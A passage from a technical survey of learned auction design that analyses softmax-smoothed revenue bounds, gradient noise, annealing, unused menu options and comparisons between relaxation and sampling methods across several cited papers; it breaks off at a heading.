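To limit that second part, they fix the values of all items but one and let the remaining value rise. If option k includes more of this item than the winner, d shrinks at a rate equal to the difference in allocation. Since d starts at no more than s and cannot go below zero, this difference, added up over all the near-ties, is at most s. Two options can therefore nearly tie over a wide range of valuations only if their allocations, and hence their prices, are similar.

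The slice covers a narrow range of values, but it could still contain many buyers. A density of at most X limits its contribution to Xs per item, or mXs in total. Without this limit, the bound fails. For example, if every buyer values the item at exactly 1 and the price is 1, exact revenue is 1 but smoothed revenue is 1/2, however large κ is. The revenue loss is still small in that case, as the last row of the table shows, because training moves the price slightly below 1.

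Each option thus contributes at most s + mXs + (1 + s)e^(−κs). Setting s = ln(κ/X)/κ and summing the contributions of K + 1 options gives the bound. A similar argument covers options that cost less than the winner.

With one item, X = 1 and κ = 1,000, the bound for a single option is about 0.03. The true value gap never exceeds 0.0007, so the bound is loose but still informative. With 1,000 options, as in RochetNet, the bound is about 15, although revenue cannot exceed 1. Lowering it to 0.01 would require a κ of about 3 million. The result proves that the gap vanishes as κ grows, and Hertrich and colleagues present it as a way to trade smoothness against provable accuracy by tuning κ. At the settings people use, however, the bound is too large to guarantee anything.

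Buyers use few of the options in a trained menu. Hertrich and colleagues note that in one of Dütting and colleagues' experiments, buyers used only 59 of the 10,000 options. Even if one could drop the rest from the formula, the bound for 59 options and one item would be 0.89, still close to the maximum possible revenue.

### The number of options matters less than the bound suggests

The factor K + 1 comes from treating every option as if it alone could take nearly all the weight. But softmax weights add up to 1, so a thousand nearly tied options have to share that total. The lemma in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* shows that the lead the winner needs grows slowly with the number of options. With κ = 1,000, a lead of 0.005 over a single rival is enough to keep the softmax within 0.01 of the exact choice, and a lead of 0.012 is enough with 1,000 rivals.

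*Optimal Approximation* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) restates a result by Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar that has the same logarithm. An option drawn by a softmax scores, on average, at most ln(d)/κ below the best of d options. For 1,001 options and κ = 1,000, this bound is 0.007.

For values uniform on [0,1], this leads to a much better revenue bound. With one item, the buyer's share of the item is the slope of the buyer's utility u, so the payment is v·u′(v) − u(v). Integrating by parts turns average revenue into

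u(1) − 2∫₀¹ u(v)dv.

Smoothed revenue has the same form, with smooth versions of the maximum in place of u. Each is within ln(K+1)/κ of u, so the value gap is at most 2·ln(K+1)/κ. With 1,000 options and κ = 1,000, this is 0.014, roughly a thousandth of the earlier bound. For m items with independent uniform values, the factor of 2 becomes m + 1. A density that isn't flat adds terms that depend on its slope.

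With two items, the value gap is then at most 0.021 and the revenue loss at most 0.041, which is 7.5 percent of the optimal revenue of 0.550. This guarantee is weak, and it assumes that training finds the surrogate's global maximum.

Epasto and colleagues also construct a piecewise linear alternative to the softmax that gives no weight to an option whose score is more than a chosen δ below the best. A designer who used it for the posted price would count no false sales to buyers with values more than δ below the price. Those buyers would also contribute nothing to the gradient, so if the price were more than δ above every buyer's value, the gradient would be zero and training would not lower the price.

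### Several bidders

For AMAs with n bidders and equal weights, the bound of Hertrich and colleagues is

n(K+1)/(eκ) + nmX(K+1)/κ · (1 + ln(κ/X)).

Its two parts follow Duan and colleagues' split of AMA revenue. The first term covers the remainder made of maxima. An option whose score is d below the best lowers the softmax average by at most d·e^(−κd), which never exceeds 1/(eκ), and the proof sums this bound over all options. The second term covers the value of the winning allocation, by applying the earlier argument about near-ties to each bidder and item.

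The bound is too loose to be useful for Curry and colleagues' lottery AMA with two bidders and two uniform items. If each bidder's total value is scaled to at most 1, revenue cannot exceed 2, but with κ = 100 and 2,048 allocations the bound is about 2,300. The logarithmic argument also applies here and gives a bound of n(m+1)·ln(K+1)/κ for uniform values on [0,1]. This is 0.46, and the learned auction earned 0.868, so even the better bound allows the softmax to misstate revenue by about half. With κ = 1,000, the better bound would be 0.046.

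### What the experiments allow

Measured losses are far smaller than any of these bounds. In the single-buyer problem with values on [4,7] and [4,16], Dütting and colleagues report revenue within 0.02 percent of the optimum. That shortfall includes every source of error, such as the finite menu, incomplete training and sampling noise in the test, so the loss from the softmax can't be larger unless sampling noise made the measured shortfall too small. The experiments don't measure the value gap, but a large gap would do no harm if it were about the same for all good menus.

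With several bidders, the optimum is usually unknown, so a shortfall is harder to measure. *GemNet* (2024) trains a menu for each bidder that depends on the other bidders' bids. It uses a softmax whose scaling factor "controls the quality of the approximation". After training, it adjusts the menus so that the bidders' choices never conflict, which makes the auction exactly truthful. Its revenue is therefore a lower bound on what the best truthful auction can earn.

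*Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) gives an upper limit on the revenue of truthful auctions. It replaces the constraints that make an auction truthful with penalties for violating them. For any valid set of penalties, the best revenue in this relaxed problem is at least as high as that of any truthful auction. A neural network is trained to find penalties that lower this limit as far as possible. The network's structure guarantees that the penalties meet a balance condition, without which the limit would be infinite. The method uses a coarse grid of values, and for uniformly distributed values a further step turns the result into a valid limit for continuous ones.

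For two items, the upper limit on revenue is within 1.8 percent of GemNet's revenue with two bidders and within 3.7 percent with three. GemNet's combined losses from the softmax, the training and the later adjustment of the menus cannot exceed these margins. The true loss may well be smaller, since the method used to compute the limit is not exact. For one buyer and two items, where the optimum is known, the limit was within 0.6 percent of the optimal revenue.

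Jiang and colleagues also found that RegretNet's revenue can exceed their upper limit for truthful auctions. The excess comes from RegretNet's violations of truthfulness. A designer who took RegretNet's revenue as the optimum would overestimate how much revenue a truthful auction loses when it is trained on a softmax.

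## What makes training unstable: sharpness, noise and unused options

The bounds on smoothed revenue are a reason to use a high κ, which makes the softmax sharp. But the boundary term then comes from the few buyers whose values are very close to the price, so raising κ makes the gradient noisier as it reduces the bias. A sharp softmax also gives almost no gradient to options that buyers are not close to choosing, so training can leave most of a menu unused.

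### Noise in the posted-price gradient

Let q be the smoothed probability that a buyer with value v buys at price p. This buyer adds −κpq(1 − q) to the boundary term. With κ = 1,000 and a price of 1/2, a buyer whose value equals the price adds −125, while a buyer whose value is 0.01 higher adds only −0.02. If values are uniform, the average over buyers is −p, or −0.5.

The scatter around this average depends on the second moment, which is the average square:

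κ²p² ∫₀¹ q²(1 − q)² dv

As v rises, q rises at the rate κq(1 − q), so we can integrate over q instead:

κp² ∫₀¹ q(1 − q) dq = p²κ/6

At κ = 1,000 and p = 1/2, the variance of a single buyer's gradient is about 42. Averaging over 32,768 buyers gives a standard error of about 0.04, while averaging over 128 buyers, RegretNet's batch size, gives 0.57. The true derivative is 1 − 2p, so with 128 buyers the standard error is larger than the derivative's magnitude at most prices. RegretNet can use small batches partly because its allocation starts soft and sharpens only as much as training makes it.

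If the seller keeps taking gradient steps of size 0.1, the price keeps fluctuating around 1/2. With uniform values, the average revenue lost equals the average squared distance between the price and 1/2.

| Buyers per step | κ | Standard error of the gradient | Typical distance from the best price | Average revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
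| 128 | 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 32,768 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.00004 |

In the third row, the seller loses 3.6 percent of revenue because the price wanders. A lower κ or a larger batch nearly removes this loss. Smaller steps would too, but training would take longer.

Uniform values hide most of the softmax gradient's bias, which shrinks as κ grows. With the density 2v, the bias is about 3.3/κ², while the variance still grows in proportion to κ. For one batch of 32,768 buyers, the total error is smallest at a κ of about 30. The best κ grows only with the fifth root of the number of buyers, so even for all 655 million buyers in a RochetNet training run it is about 200. RochetNet's κ of 1,000 is sharper than this example needs, but its batches are large enough that the extra noise does no harm.

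### Noise from random perturbations

Gaussian smoothing has a similar law. If the program moves the price by σε, where ε is a standard normal number, it changes the decision of buyers whose values lie between the old price and the new one. They are a fraction σ|ε| of all buyers, and each contributes about p|ε|/σ to the estimate in absolute terms. The second moment is therefore

p² · E|ε|³ / σ ≈ 1.6p²/σ.

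With σ = 0.01 and p = 1/2 this is 40, nearly the same as for a softmax with κ = 1,000. But the Gaussian noise blurs the decision over a range of prices more than five times as wide, which gives more bias for the same variance. Drawing more perturbations for each buyer lowers the second moment to 0.28p²/σ at best, because the buyers still vary.

Extra parameters add noise. Suppose the price is one of d parameters and the others have no effect on this buyer. When a perturbation loses the sale, the formula multiplies the lost revenue by the random number drawn for each parameter, including the irrelevant ones. The gradient estimate for each irrelevant parameter is therefore pure noise with a second moment of 0.8p²/σ, and the total over all parameters is 0.8(d + 1)p²/σ. A softmax gives the irrelevant parameters a derivative of exactly zero. This noise averages out over many draws, unlike the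 missing term that made revenue fall in OD-VVCA's training curves.

### Sharpening the softmax during training

Many designers use annealing: they start with a blunt softmax and sharpen it during training by raising κ. Suppose the price has drifted to 1.05, above every buyer's value. With κ = 25, the average gradient is −0.22, so training lowers the price. If κ is 2,000 instead, the gradient has a magnitude of about 10⁻⁴³ and the price stays where it is. Once the price is close to its best value, the designer can raise κ to remove the remaining bias.

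*DiffAuction*, from October 2026, covers the same range of κ. Its AMA chooses among 19 ways of sharing a generated image between advertisers, or no advertisement. The temperature falls from 0.04 to 0.0005 over 5,000 updates, halving about every 790 updates. Each update uses 512 valuation profiles. For the posted price at 1/2, this schedule would raise the standard error of the boundary term from 0.04 to 0.40. The program also shortens any gradient with norm above 10 and keeps the weights and boosts within fixed limits, so that one unlucky batch can't move them too far.

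With this schedule the last updates are the noisiest, so the final version of the auction may not be the best. This is another reason to keep the version with the highest exact revenue on held-out profiles. The program chooses among three training runs in the same way. Picking the best of many versions favours those that were lucky on the held-out profiles, but this luck doesn't inflate the reported revenue, which comes from 131,072 fresh profiles.

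Training starts from a simple auction based on Myerson's formula, with equal weights and fixed boosts. For two advertisers whose values vary smoothly with their share of the image, training raised revenue from 0.404 to 0.424. When every way of sharing the image had an independent value, revenue rose from 0.565 to 0.854. These gains come from learning the weights and boosts, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of annealing.

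Auction papers report only a few brief tests of sharpness. Changing the annealing schedule made no significant difference to Neural Auction, the system tested on Taobao. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* describes its final results as relatively insensitive to the temperature, the learning rate and the other settings, although its networks keep oscillating. With a κ of 33 and 3,000 samples per update, the standard error on the posted price would be only 0.02, so sampling noise may not be the main cause of the oscillation. The networks are trained with Adam, a common optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Adam's steps therefore don't shrink automatically near a peak, which could keep the prices moving.

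These reports fit the posted-price example, in which a wide range of κ works well when batches are large. But they are weak evidence about menus with thousands of options, where sharpness also determines which options training can improve.

### Options that no buyer chooses

Let wₖ be the softmax weight of option k for one buyer, pₖ its price, and p̄ the weighted average price over the whole menu. The derivative of smoothed revenue with respect to pₖ is

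wₖ · [1 − κ(pₖ − p̄)].

The derivative with respect to the option's allocation also contains the factor wₖ, the option's weight. If the option's score is 0.05 below the best one and κ is 1,000, this weight is at most e⁻⁵⁰. If that is true for every buyer, the option gets practically no gradient, and it can become competitive again only if training changes the other options enough.

The bracket helps explain why options drop out. If an option costs less than the average p̄, its derivative is positive, so training raises its price and fewer buyers choose it. If it costs more than p̄ by over 1/κ, training lowers its price and more buyers choose it. The seller earns more when buyers move to expensive options, but these updates tend to push cheap options out of use. RochetNet sets all prices to zero at the start, so at least no option starts out too expensive for every buyer.

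Few options survive. In the RochetNet test where buyers used 59 of 10,000 options, the optimal menu is infinite, so a small menu was not the obvious result. Curry and colleagues counted every allocation that won at least once in 100,000 test profiles:

| Lottery AMA | Allocations at the start | Allocations used after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 4 items, distribution that rewards lotteries | 2,048 | 8 to 15 |
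| 2 bidders, 2 items, uniform on [0,1] | 4,096 | 7 to 10 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items, uniform on [0,1] | 4,096 | 58 to 64 |

One of the auctions in the first row used ten allocations and never touched the other 2,038.

A small menu can earn close to the optimal revenue. With two items and values uniform on [0,1], the optimal menu has four options, counting the option to buy nothing. *Automated Mechanism Design via Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced an early menu-learning network called MenuNet, proves that the best menu with three options earns 59/108, or about 0.546, less than 1 percent below the optimum. That menu sells the first item for 2/3 or both items for 5/6, but never the second item alone, even though the two items' values have the same distribution. Training the network produced this menu's shape before the researchers derived it. With only two options, the seller offers just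 the bundle and earns about 0.544.

If four options are enough, the thousands of others may help by giving training more chances of a good start. Curry and colleagues tested this by taking the allocations that their best auctions used, resetting them to their values before training, and retraining with only those. For two bidders and two uniform items, these small menus earned 0.870 on average, while random menus of the same size earned 0.772. On the distribution that rewards lotteries, the averages were 1.836 and 1.197. A small menu can therefore train well if it starts with the right allocations, and a large random menu is more likely to include them.

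Auctions trained from the same starting point on different random valuations mostly ended up using the same allocations. The overlap between runs, measured as the number of shared allocations divided by the number used in either run, was 0.64 to 0.82. Runs from different starting points had no overlap, but this means little because two random sets of ten allocations among thousands would rarely share a member. The high overlap from a shared start suggests that the starting values largely determine which allocations stay in use.

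Duan and colleagues also found that larger menus generally raised AMenuNet's revenue in three settings, although they took more computation.

### Paths between good menus

Menu size also matters for escaping poor local optima. Hertrich and colleagues call two menus ε-mode-connected if the seller can change one into the other continuously without revenue ever falling more than ε below that of the worse menu. If a poor menu is connected in this way to the best one, there is a path from it to the best menu along which revenue never drops more than ε below its starting level.

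Connectivity can fail when the menu has a single option. In the paper's two-peaked example, revenue peaks at prices of 1/3 and 0.817 and dips to 0.133 between them. A lottery doesn't avoid the dip, because selling the item with probability x for a payment p earns x times as much as selling it outright at a price of p/x. Every path from one peak to the other therefore passes through a menu that earns at most 0.133.

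Two more options remove the dip. The seller can list each of the two best prices twice and change the options together:

| Option | Menu at the lower peak | Halfway | Menu at the higher peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | item for 0.333 | half a chance for 0.167 | nothing |
| 3 | nothing | half a chance for 0.408 | item for 0.817 |
| 4 | item for 0.333 | item for 0.575 | item for 0.817 |

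Halfway along, buyers with values above 0.817 take the item for 0.575, and the other buyers with values above 1/3 take the coin toss for 0.167. Revenue is 0.196, midway between 0.167 and 0.225.

Hertrich and colleagues generalize this construction. If a buyer would choose option i from one menu and option j from the other, the path needs a slot that changes from i to j. There are enough slots for all the pairs if each menu has K options plus the null option and buyers use at most √(K+1) of them. The theorem also allows buyers to choose other options with probability up to ε. The seller first raises the prices of those options until no buyer chooses them, which reduces revenue by at most ε if a buyer's values add up to at most 1. The path has five straight pieces. A RochetNet menu with 59 used options out of 10,000 meets the condition, because the limit is 100.

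Another of their theorems covers any two menus, regardless of which options buyers use, but each menu must have at least ⌈4/ε²⌉^(2n) options for n items. The proof rounds every allocation to a grid and lowers all prices slightly so that buyers don't switch to much cheaper options. Buyers then use only the cheapest option at each grid point, and the number of grid points is at most the square root of the menu size. For two items and ε = 0.1, each menu needs at least 25.6 billion options. For an AMA with m bidders, the required size is ⌈16m³/ε²⌉^(2nm), or about 7 × 10³² for two bidders, two items and the same ε. No one trains menus this large, so only the theorem about used options applies in practice.

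Hertrich and colleagues emphasize that neither theorem proves that training succeeds. Even if a path exists, revenue may not rise along it. To build the table above, the seller first has to copy the item at 0.333 into an unused slot, which doesn't change revenue. Exact revenue gives no gradient towards making that copy, and a sharp softmax gives almost none, so gradient ascent does little or nothing to prepare the slots that the path needs.

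For example, the eight lottery AMA runs with two bidders and four items used at most 15 allocations, well below the limit of 45. The theorem for AMAs also counts allocations that would win if one bidder stayed away, but the runs probably still meet its condition and are connected to each other. Even so, their final revenues ranged from 1.87 to 2.16. Hertrich and colleagues suggest a larger menu when training ends in a poor local optimum, which is sensible but may take several attempts.

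### Menus that grow with the number of items

Larger menus may not be practical with many items. *Learning Truthful Mechanisms without Discretization* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the best menu grows exponentially with the number of items. One buyer values each of m items at 0 or 1 with equal probability. Selling each item separately for 1 is optimal. That rule takes only a few numbers to describe, but a menu has to list every bundle the buyer might want. This requires 2^m options, which is 1,024 for ten items and over a billion for thirty.

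Their method, TEDI, therefore learns the pricing rule with a neural network that takes any allocation and returns its price. The network's structure makes the price a convex function of the allocation, so the program can find the buyer's best choice by convex optimization instead of comparing options in a list. With ten items, TEDI earned 4.91 of the possible 5, while a learned menu earned 4.06. When Ma and colleagues kept TEDI's pricing network but limited buyers to a list of allocations, revenue fell to 3.49. This test shows how much revenue the list loses more clearly than the comparison with the learned menu, which uses a different network.

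TEDI still smooths the buyer's choice. During training, it draws allocations at random, increasingly favouring those with high utility for the buyer. Its gradient estimate compares the revenue from two draws. For the posted price, which has two outcomes, this estimate would have a second moment of p²κ/2, three times that of the softmax, so the gradient is still noisy without the list.

The advantage depends on the problem. With three buyers, values uniform on [0,1] and a cost for producing each item, GemNet's learned menus earned more than TEDI for two items but less for ten, twenty or thirty:

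| Items | GemNet | TEDI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.275 | 0.268 |
| 10 | 1.481 | 1.729 |
| 20 | 2.533 | 3.844 |
| 30 | 5.202 | 5.877 |

Training GemNet from some random starting points also ended with zero profit. Ma and colleagues suspect that selling nothing is a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although better auctions exist. Under a sharp softmax, the gradient also vanishes when a menu is priced above what anyone would pay.

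The exact optimum requires an exponential menu in the example with values of 0 or 1, but a good auction may not. For ten items with uniform values, Dütting and colleagues came within 0.003 percent of the conjectured optimum with 10,000 options. *The Menu-Size Complexity of Revenue Approximation* (2016) gives a general guarantee for one buyer with independent values. About (log n/ε)^O(n) options are enough to earn a share 1 − ε of the best revenue from n items, where O(n) means at most a constant times n. This upper limit is also exponential in n, but particular distributions may need far fewer options.

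BundleFlow keeps the menu but makes each option more flexible. Wang and colleagues report that it needed 3.6 to 9.5 times fewer training iterations than a RochetNet adapted to bundles, and about 80 percent less training time with 50 or 100 items. TEDI drops the list of options, but it assumes that the seller can make as many copies of each item as buyers want. If there is only one copy of each item, TEDI cannot prevent several buyers from choosing the same one.

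## Relaxation and sampling tried on the same auctions

For the posted price, a softmax and a random perturbation of the price both recover the boundary term, with similar noise at comparable settings. This doesn't show which finds the better auction when hundreds of prices or boosts have to change together. Few researchers have run both on the same problem. The closest comparisons involve auctions held over several rounds and auctions in which the bidders must also learn.

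### Affine maximizers for a series of sales

*Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (Curry, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) extends AMAs to a series of decisions. In its main example, a seller offers identical items one after another to bidders who each want only one. Bidders report their values once, at the start. A policy determines who gets the next item given who already has one, and the mechanism chooses the policy with the highest weighted welfare plus boosts. Every possible action at every stage has its own boost, and a boost for withholding an item acts as a minimum price. Payments follow the AMA formula, so the mechanism is truthful.

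The best policy changes in jumps as the boosts change. Curry and colleagues compare three ways to search for good boosts:

- Grid search tries 10,000 combinations of weights and boosts on 2,000 valuation profiles each.
- The zeroth-order method estimates each gradient from 20 profiles and 20 Gaussian perturbations with standard deviation 0.05.
- The regularized method adds an entropy term of strength α = 0.01 to the mechanism's objective. This rewards spreading the choice over several actions, so the choice varies smoothly and the program can differentiate it.

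For a single decision, the regularized choice is exactly a softmax with κ = 1/α, which is 100 here. Both gradient methods differentiate the continuous part of revenue directly, much as OD-VVCA does, but they handle the policy's jumps differently. All three methods use the exact rule at test time.

A theorem in the paper shows that regularized revenue converges to exact revenue as α falls to zero, for any fixed weights and boosts. For a single valuation profile, the distance between the regularized and exact choices is at most proportional to exp(−Δ/(αR)), where Δ is the lead of the best policy over the next best and R measures the size of the feasible set. Exact ties have probability zero, so the distance vanishes for almost every profile, and so does the difference in average revenue. The average needn't converge exponentially, because some profiles are always close to a tie and averaging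 the bound over them gives an error proportional to α. The theorem covers only the difference in revenue, so it doesn't show that the best regularized mechanism is close to the best exact one.

The paper does not report the optimum, but Myerson's theory gives it for values uniform on [0,1]. The seller earns the most by selling to the highest bidders at a minimum price of 1/2, and the AMA can do this with a boost of 1/2 for each withheld item.

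| Bidders, items | VCG | Grid search | Zeroth-order | Regularized | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.494 | 0.489 | 0.500 |
| 3, 2 | 0.500 | 0.608 | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.719 |
| 4, 2 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.878 | 0.833 | 0.900 |
| 5, 2 | 1.000 | 1.005 | 1.008 | 0.997 | 1.047 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 0.472 | 0.383 | 0.417 | 0.500 |
| 3, 3 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.645 | 0.724 | 0.750 |
| 4, 3 | 0.601 | 0.732 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.988 |
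| 5, 3 | 0.999 | 0.714 | 1.063 | 1.074 | 1.203 |

The zeroth-order method did better with two items and the regularized one with three, although about half of the differences are close to the standard error of up to 0.007. The pattern is plausible because more items mean more boosts, which makes random perturbations noisier. But in six of the eight rows, the better method was further from the optimum than from the other method. With two bidders and three items, both did worse than grid search on a problem where a posted price of 1/2 for each bidder is optimal.

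When bidder i's values were uniform on [0, i], the regularized method earned 7 to 32 percent more than the zeroth-order method in seven of eight settings and tied in the other. (The paper seems to have rescaled these revenues. With two bidders and two items, posted prices of 1/2 and 1 would earn 0.75 on the stated ranges, but the best reported figure is 0.367.) When Curry and colleagues instead assigned tasks to workers to minimize the finishing time, the zeroth-order method was ahead in all eight tests, but by at most 5 percent, and many of those gaps were within the noise.

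For the sales, the zeroth-order method took under 0.2 hours, the regularized method under 1.1 hours and grid search up to 31 hours. Curry and colleagues conclude that the better gradient depends on the setting. Their evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion, because the zeroth-order method used a learning rate ten times as high and they did little tuning.

### Menus that change as items sell

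*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Combinatorial Auctions* (Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies auctions in which the seller visits bidders in a fixed order. Each bidder sees a price for every bundle of the remaining items, takes the best option and leaves. The auction is truthful for the same reason as a single-buyer menu. With ten items, each menu has 1,024 prices.

The best prices depend on what later bidders might pay. Suppose the seller has one item and visits two bidders with values uniform on [0,1]. The last bidder should face a price of 1/2, which earns 1/4 on average. An unsold item is therefore worth 1/4 when the seller meets the first bidder, and the first price p should maximize

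p(1 − p) + p/4.

The derivative is (1 − p) − (p − 1/4). The boundary term is smaller than for a single buyer because losing the first sale costs the seller p − 1/4 instead of p. The best first price is 5/8, which gives total revenue of 0.391.

Ravindranath and colleagues extend RochetNet's softmax objective. They add the price of each bundle T to the expected later revenue φ(T), then weight the sum by the softmax probability that the bidder chooses T. In small auctions, they can train a separate menu for each bidder and each set of remaining items, working from the last bidder back to the first. But ten bidders and ten items require 10,240 menus. Their faster method, fitted policy iteration, uses one network to predict later revenue and another to set prices, and alternates between improving the two.

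They compare this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. PPO treats the bidders as a black box. It tries randomly varied prices and makes the more profitable ones more likely.

| Setting | Prices per menu | Items sold separately | PPO | Fitted policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bidders, 5 items, additive | 32 | 3.00 | 3.09 | 3.12 |
| 10 bidders, 10 items, each wants one | 11 | 5.92 | 5.96 | 6.00 |
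| 10 bidders, 10 items, additive | 1,024 | 7.41 | 6.68 | 7.59 |
| 10 bidders, 10 items, independent bundle values | 1,024 | 6.20 | 4.19 | 7.00 |
| 10 bidders, 10 items, item values plus a bundle term | 1,024 | 22.25 | 23.82 | 24.48 |

On short menus, PPO earned nearly as much as the softmax method. With 1,024 prices, the softmax method earned 3 to 67 percent more than PPO. It also took under 20 minutes on one graphics processor, while PPO took about 5 hours with additive values and 12 hours with more complex values. Fitted policy iteration earned about as much as the separately trained menus, so the two-network shortcut lost almost no revenue.

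For even larger auctions, Ravindranath and colleagues used one price per item plus an entry fee. With 50 bidders and 50 items, fitted policy iteration earned 46.71, only slightly more than the 46.47 earned by selling the items separately, and PPO earned 43.64.

Ravindranath and colleagues also tried soft actor-critic (SAC) and a related method, DDPG. Both train a critic network to predict revenue from the prices, then use the critic's slope to improve the prices. They call both methods unstable and worse than PPO but give no figures. *Zero Collapse* (2026) describes a similar problem for bidders in repeated auctions. Some of its actor-critic runs improved substantially and then collapsed to near-zero reward, where a bidder gets few informative samples. An inaccurate critic can give the learner wrong gradients, just as the slopes of *NGA*'s evaluator could make a straight-through gradient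 wrong.

The softmax method and PPO differ in the information they use as well as in their gradients. The softmax method uses a model of how bidders choose, so for each sampled valuation it can take into account all 1,024 bundles and the later revenue from each. PPO receives only the bidder's choice and payment. A seller who can simulate bidders has the extra information and should use it, but the result doesn't show how a zeroth-order method with the same information would perform.

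The same confusion over temperature appears in the settings. The algorithm divides utilities by τ, and the hyperparameter tables give τ = 100. Dividing values of at most 10 by 100 would make the softmax almost uniform, so 100 is probably the value of the multiplier κ.

### Bidders who learn to bid

The designer of a truthful auction doesn't have to predict bids. In a first-price auction, each bidder has to learn how far below their value to bid, and they face a gradient problem like the seller's. The derivative of a bidder's payoff omits the profit from overtaking a rival, so following it drives bids to zero.

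Kohring and colleagues smooth both the allocation and the price. Each bidder gets a share of the item given by a softmax of the bids with temperature λ, and pays that share of the winner's price. Suppose a bidder with value 0.80 bids 0.40 and loses to a bid of 0.41. With λ = 0.01, the bidder gets 27 percent of the item and pays 27 percent of 0.41, and the derivative of its payoff with respect to its bid is about +7.7 instead of 0. Large positive derivatives like this in close contests provide the missing incentive to bid more. If the bidder instead bid 0.50, it would win nearly the whole item, and the derivative would be about −1, as in the real auction.

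The average of these derivatives is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected utility in the smoothed auction, but not in the original one. Kohring and colleagues compare this estimate with two zeroth-order methods, which keep the exact auction but are also unbiased only for a modified objective. One is evolutionary search, which averages utility over random changes to the parameters of the bidding strategy. *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (2021) applies this method to auctions. The other method, REINFORCE, randomizes the bids instead of the parameters.

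If no bidder can gain more than ε by deviating in the smoothed auction, none can gain more than ε plus a constant times λ in the real one. The proof bounds the difference in utility between the two auctions and applies that bound twice, once to the learned strategy and once to the deviation. It requires bid functions to be strictly increasing and never too flat. For two bidders with uniform values and λ = 0.01, this limit on the average gain is 0.07, which is large compared with an equilibrium profit of 1/6. In the single-item first-price experiment, the largest measured gain was about 0.004.

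The table gives the root-mean-square difference between the learned bids and the known equilibrium after 2,000 training steps, with the seconds per step in brackets:

| Auction | Evolutionary search | REINFORCE | Smoothed auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, 1 item | 0.011 (0.155) | 0.021 (0.009) | 0.005 (0.009) |
| First-price, 8 items | 0.104 (0.206) | 0.187 (0.012) | 0.036 (0.012) |
| Second-price, 1 item | 0.012 (0.170) | 0.028 (0.009) | 0.004 (0.011) |
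| Second-price, 8 items | 0.214 (0.869) | 0.320 (0.031) | 0.074 (0.043) |

The smoothed auction came closest to equilibrium in every row. Its steps were 15 to 20 times as fast as those of evolutionary search, which evaluates 64 perturbed strategies per step. REINFORCE was about as fast as the smoothed auction but less accurate. Its gradients became noisier as the strategies approached equilibrium, because the bids it randomizes over were then close together. With two bidders, the smoothed gradient had a lower variance than the evolutionary search gradient for every λ above 0.002.

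Bigger batches allowed a sharper softmax, with the best λ falling from 0.024 at 1,024 samples to 0.009 at 262,144. At 4 million samples, the best λ was still 0.009.

These conditions were favourable because all bidders shared one strategy, training started from honest bids, and the items did not interact. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Auction Games via Approximate Best Response* that existing methods often converge slowly with many bidders.

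### Designing an auction around its bidders

Bidders in a non-truthful auction change their strategies whenever the rules change, so the seller has to solve both problems at once. *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (Ho, Niu and colleagues, 2026) builds the smoothing into the auction itself. Neural networks score the bids, and another network scores the seller's option of keeping the item. A softmax with temperature τ turns the scores into each bidder's probability of winning an item. Bidders pay their bid times their probability of winning, so their payoffs are smooth too.

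The seller's gradient has to include how the rules change the equilibrium. Computing this effect exactly requires second derivatives of the bidders' payoffs. Ho and colleagues avoid these by solving the bidders' game twice, the second time with the seller's loss, multiplied by a small number δ, added to each bidder's costs. The shift in equilibrium, divided by δ, gives an estimate of the effect.

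This works only if bidders influence each other symmetrically. Suppose a rule x makes bidder 2 lower their strategy by x, and bidder 1 responds by raising theirs by x/2. If the seller's loss equals bidder 1's strategy, the true derivative of the loss with respect to x is 1/2. Adding δ times the loss to the bidders' costs moves bidder 1, but bidder 2 doesn't react to bidder 1, so the estimate is 0. Ho and colleagues therefore solve an auxiliary game with the influence reversed, so that bidder 2 reacts to bidder 1. Bidder 2 then moves by δ/2, and the estimate is 1/2.

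Ho and colleagues' convergence proof assumes strong monotonicity, which guarantees a single equilibrium that gradient steps can reach. Real auctions may not satisfy this condition. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equilibrium of a first-price auction lacks a property that monotonicity would imply, although gradient methods still find that equilibrium in experiments when they converge. For auctions, Ho and colleagues assume strong monotonicity only near each equilibrium. They start from an imitation of a first-price auction and take small steps, so that training can follow one equilibrium as it moves.

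They tested two-bidder auctions and replaced the softmax with a true maximum when reporting revenue:

| Auction | Learned pay-your-bid auction | Truthful benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 item, equal bidders | 0.404 | 0.417 (optimal) |
| 1 item, unequal bidders | 0.435 | 0.453 (optimal) |
| 2 items, equal bidders | 0.842 | 0.878 (GemNet) |

The learned auctions earned 3 to 4 percent less than the benchmarks. For one item and equal bidders, a first-price auction with a minimum bid of 1/2 would match the optimum, so the loss there comes from training or smoothing, not from the payment rule. The bidders learned their strategies under the softmax, so they might bid differently under a true maximum.

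In all three settings, the new method converged faster and to higher revenue than a zeroth-order method and a second-order method that computes the exact gradient. Its backward pass also took much less time than the second-order method's as the number of bidders grew. Ho and colleagues plot training curves but don't tabulate the baselines' final revenues. Every method trains an auction that contains the softmax, so the comparison tests ways to differentiate through the bidders' responses, not smooth against exact allocation. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) instead differentiate through a network trained in advance to predict equilibria. They apply it to contracts and scheduling, in games with up to 16 actions per player.

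### The missing comparison

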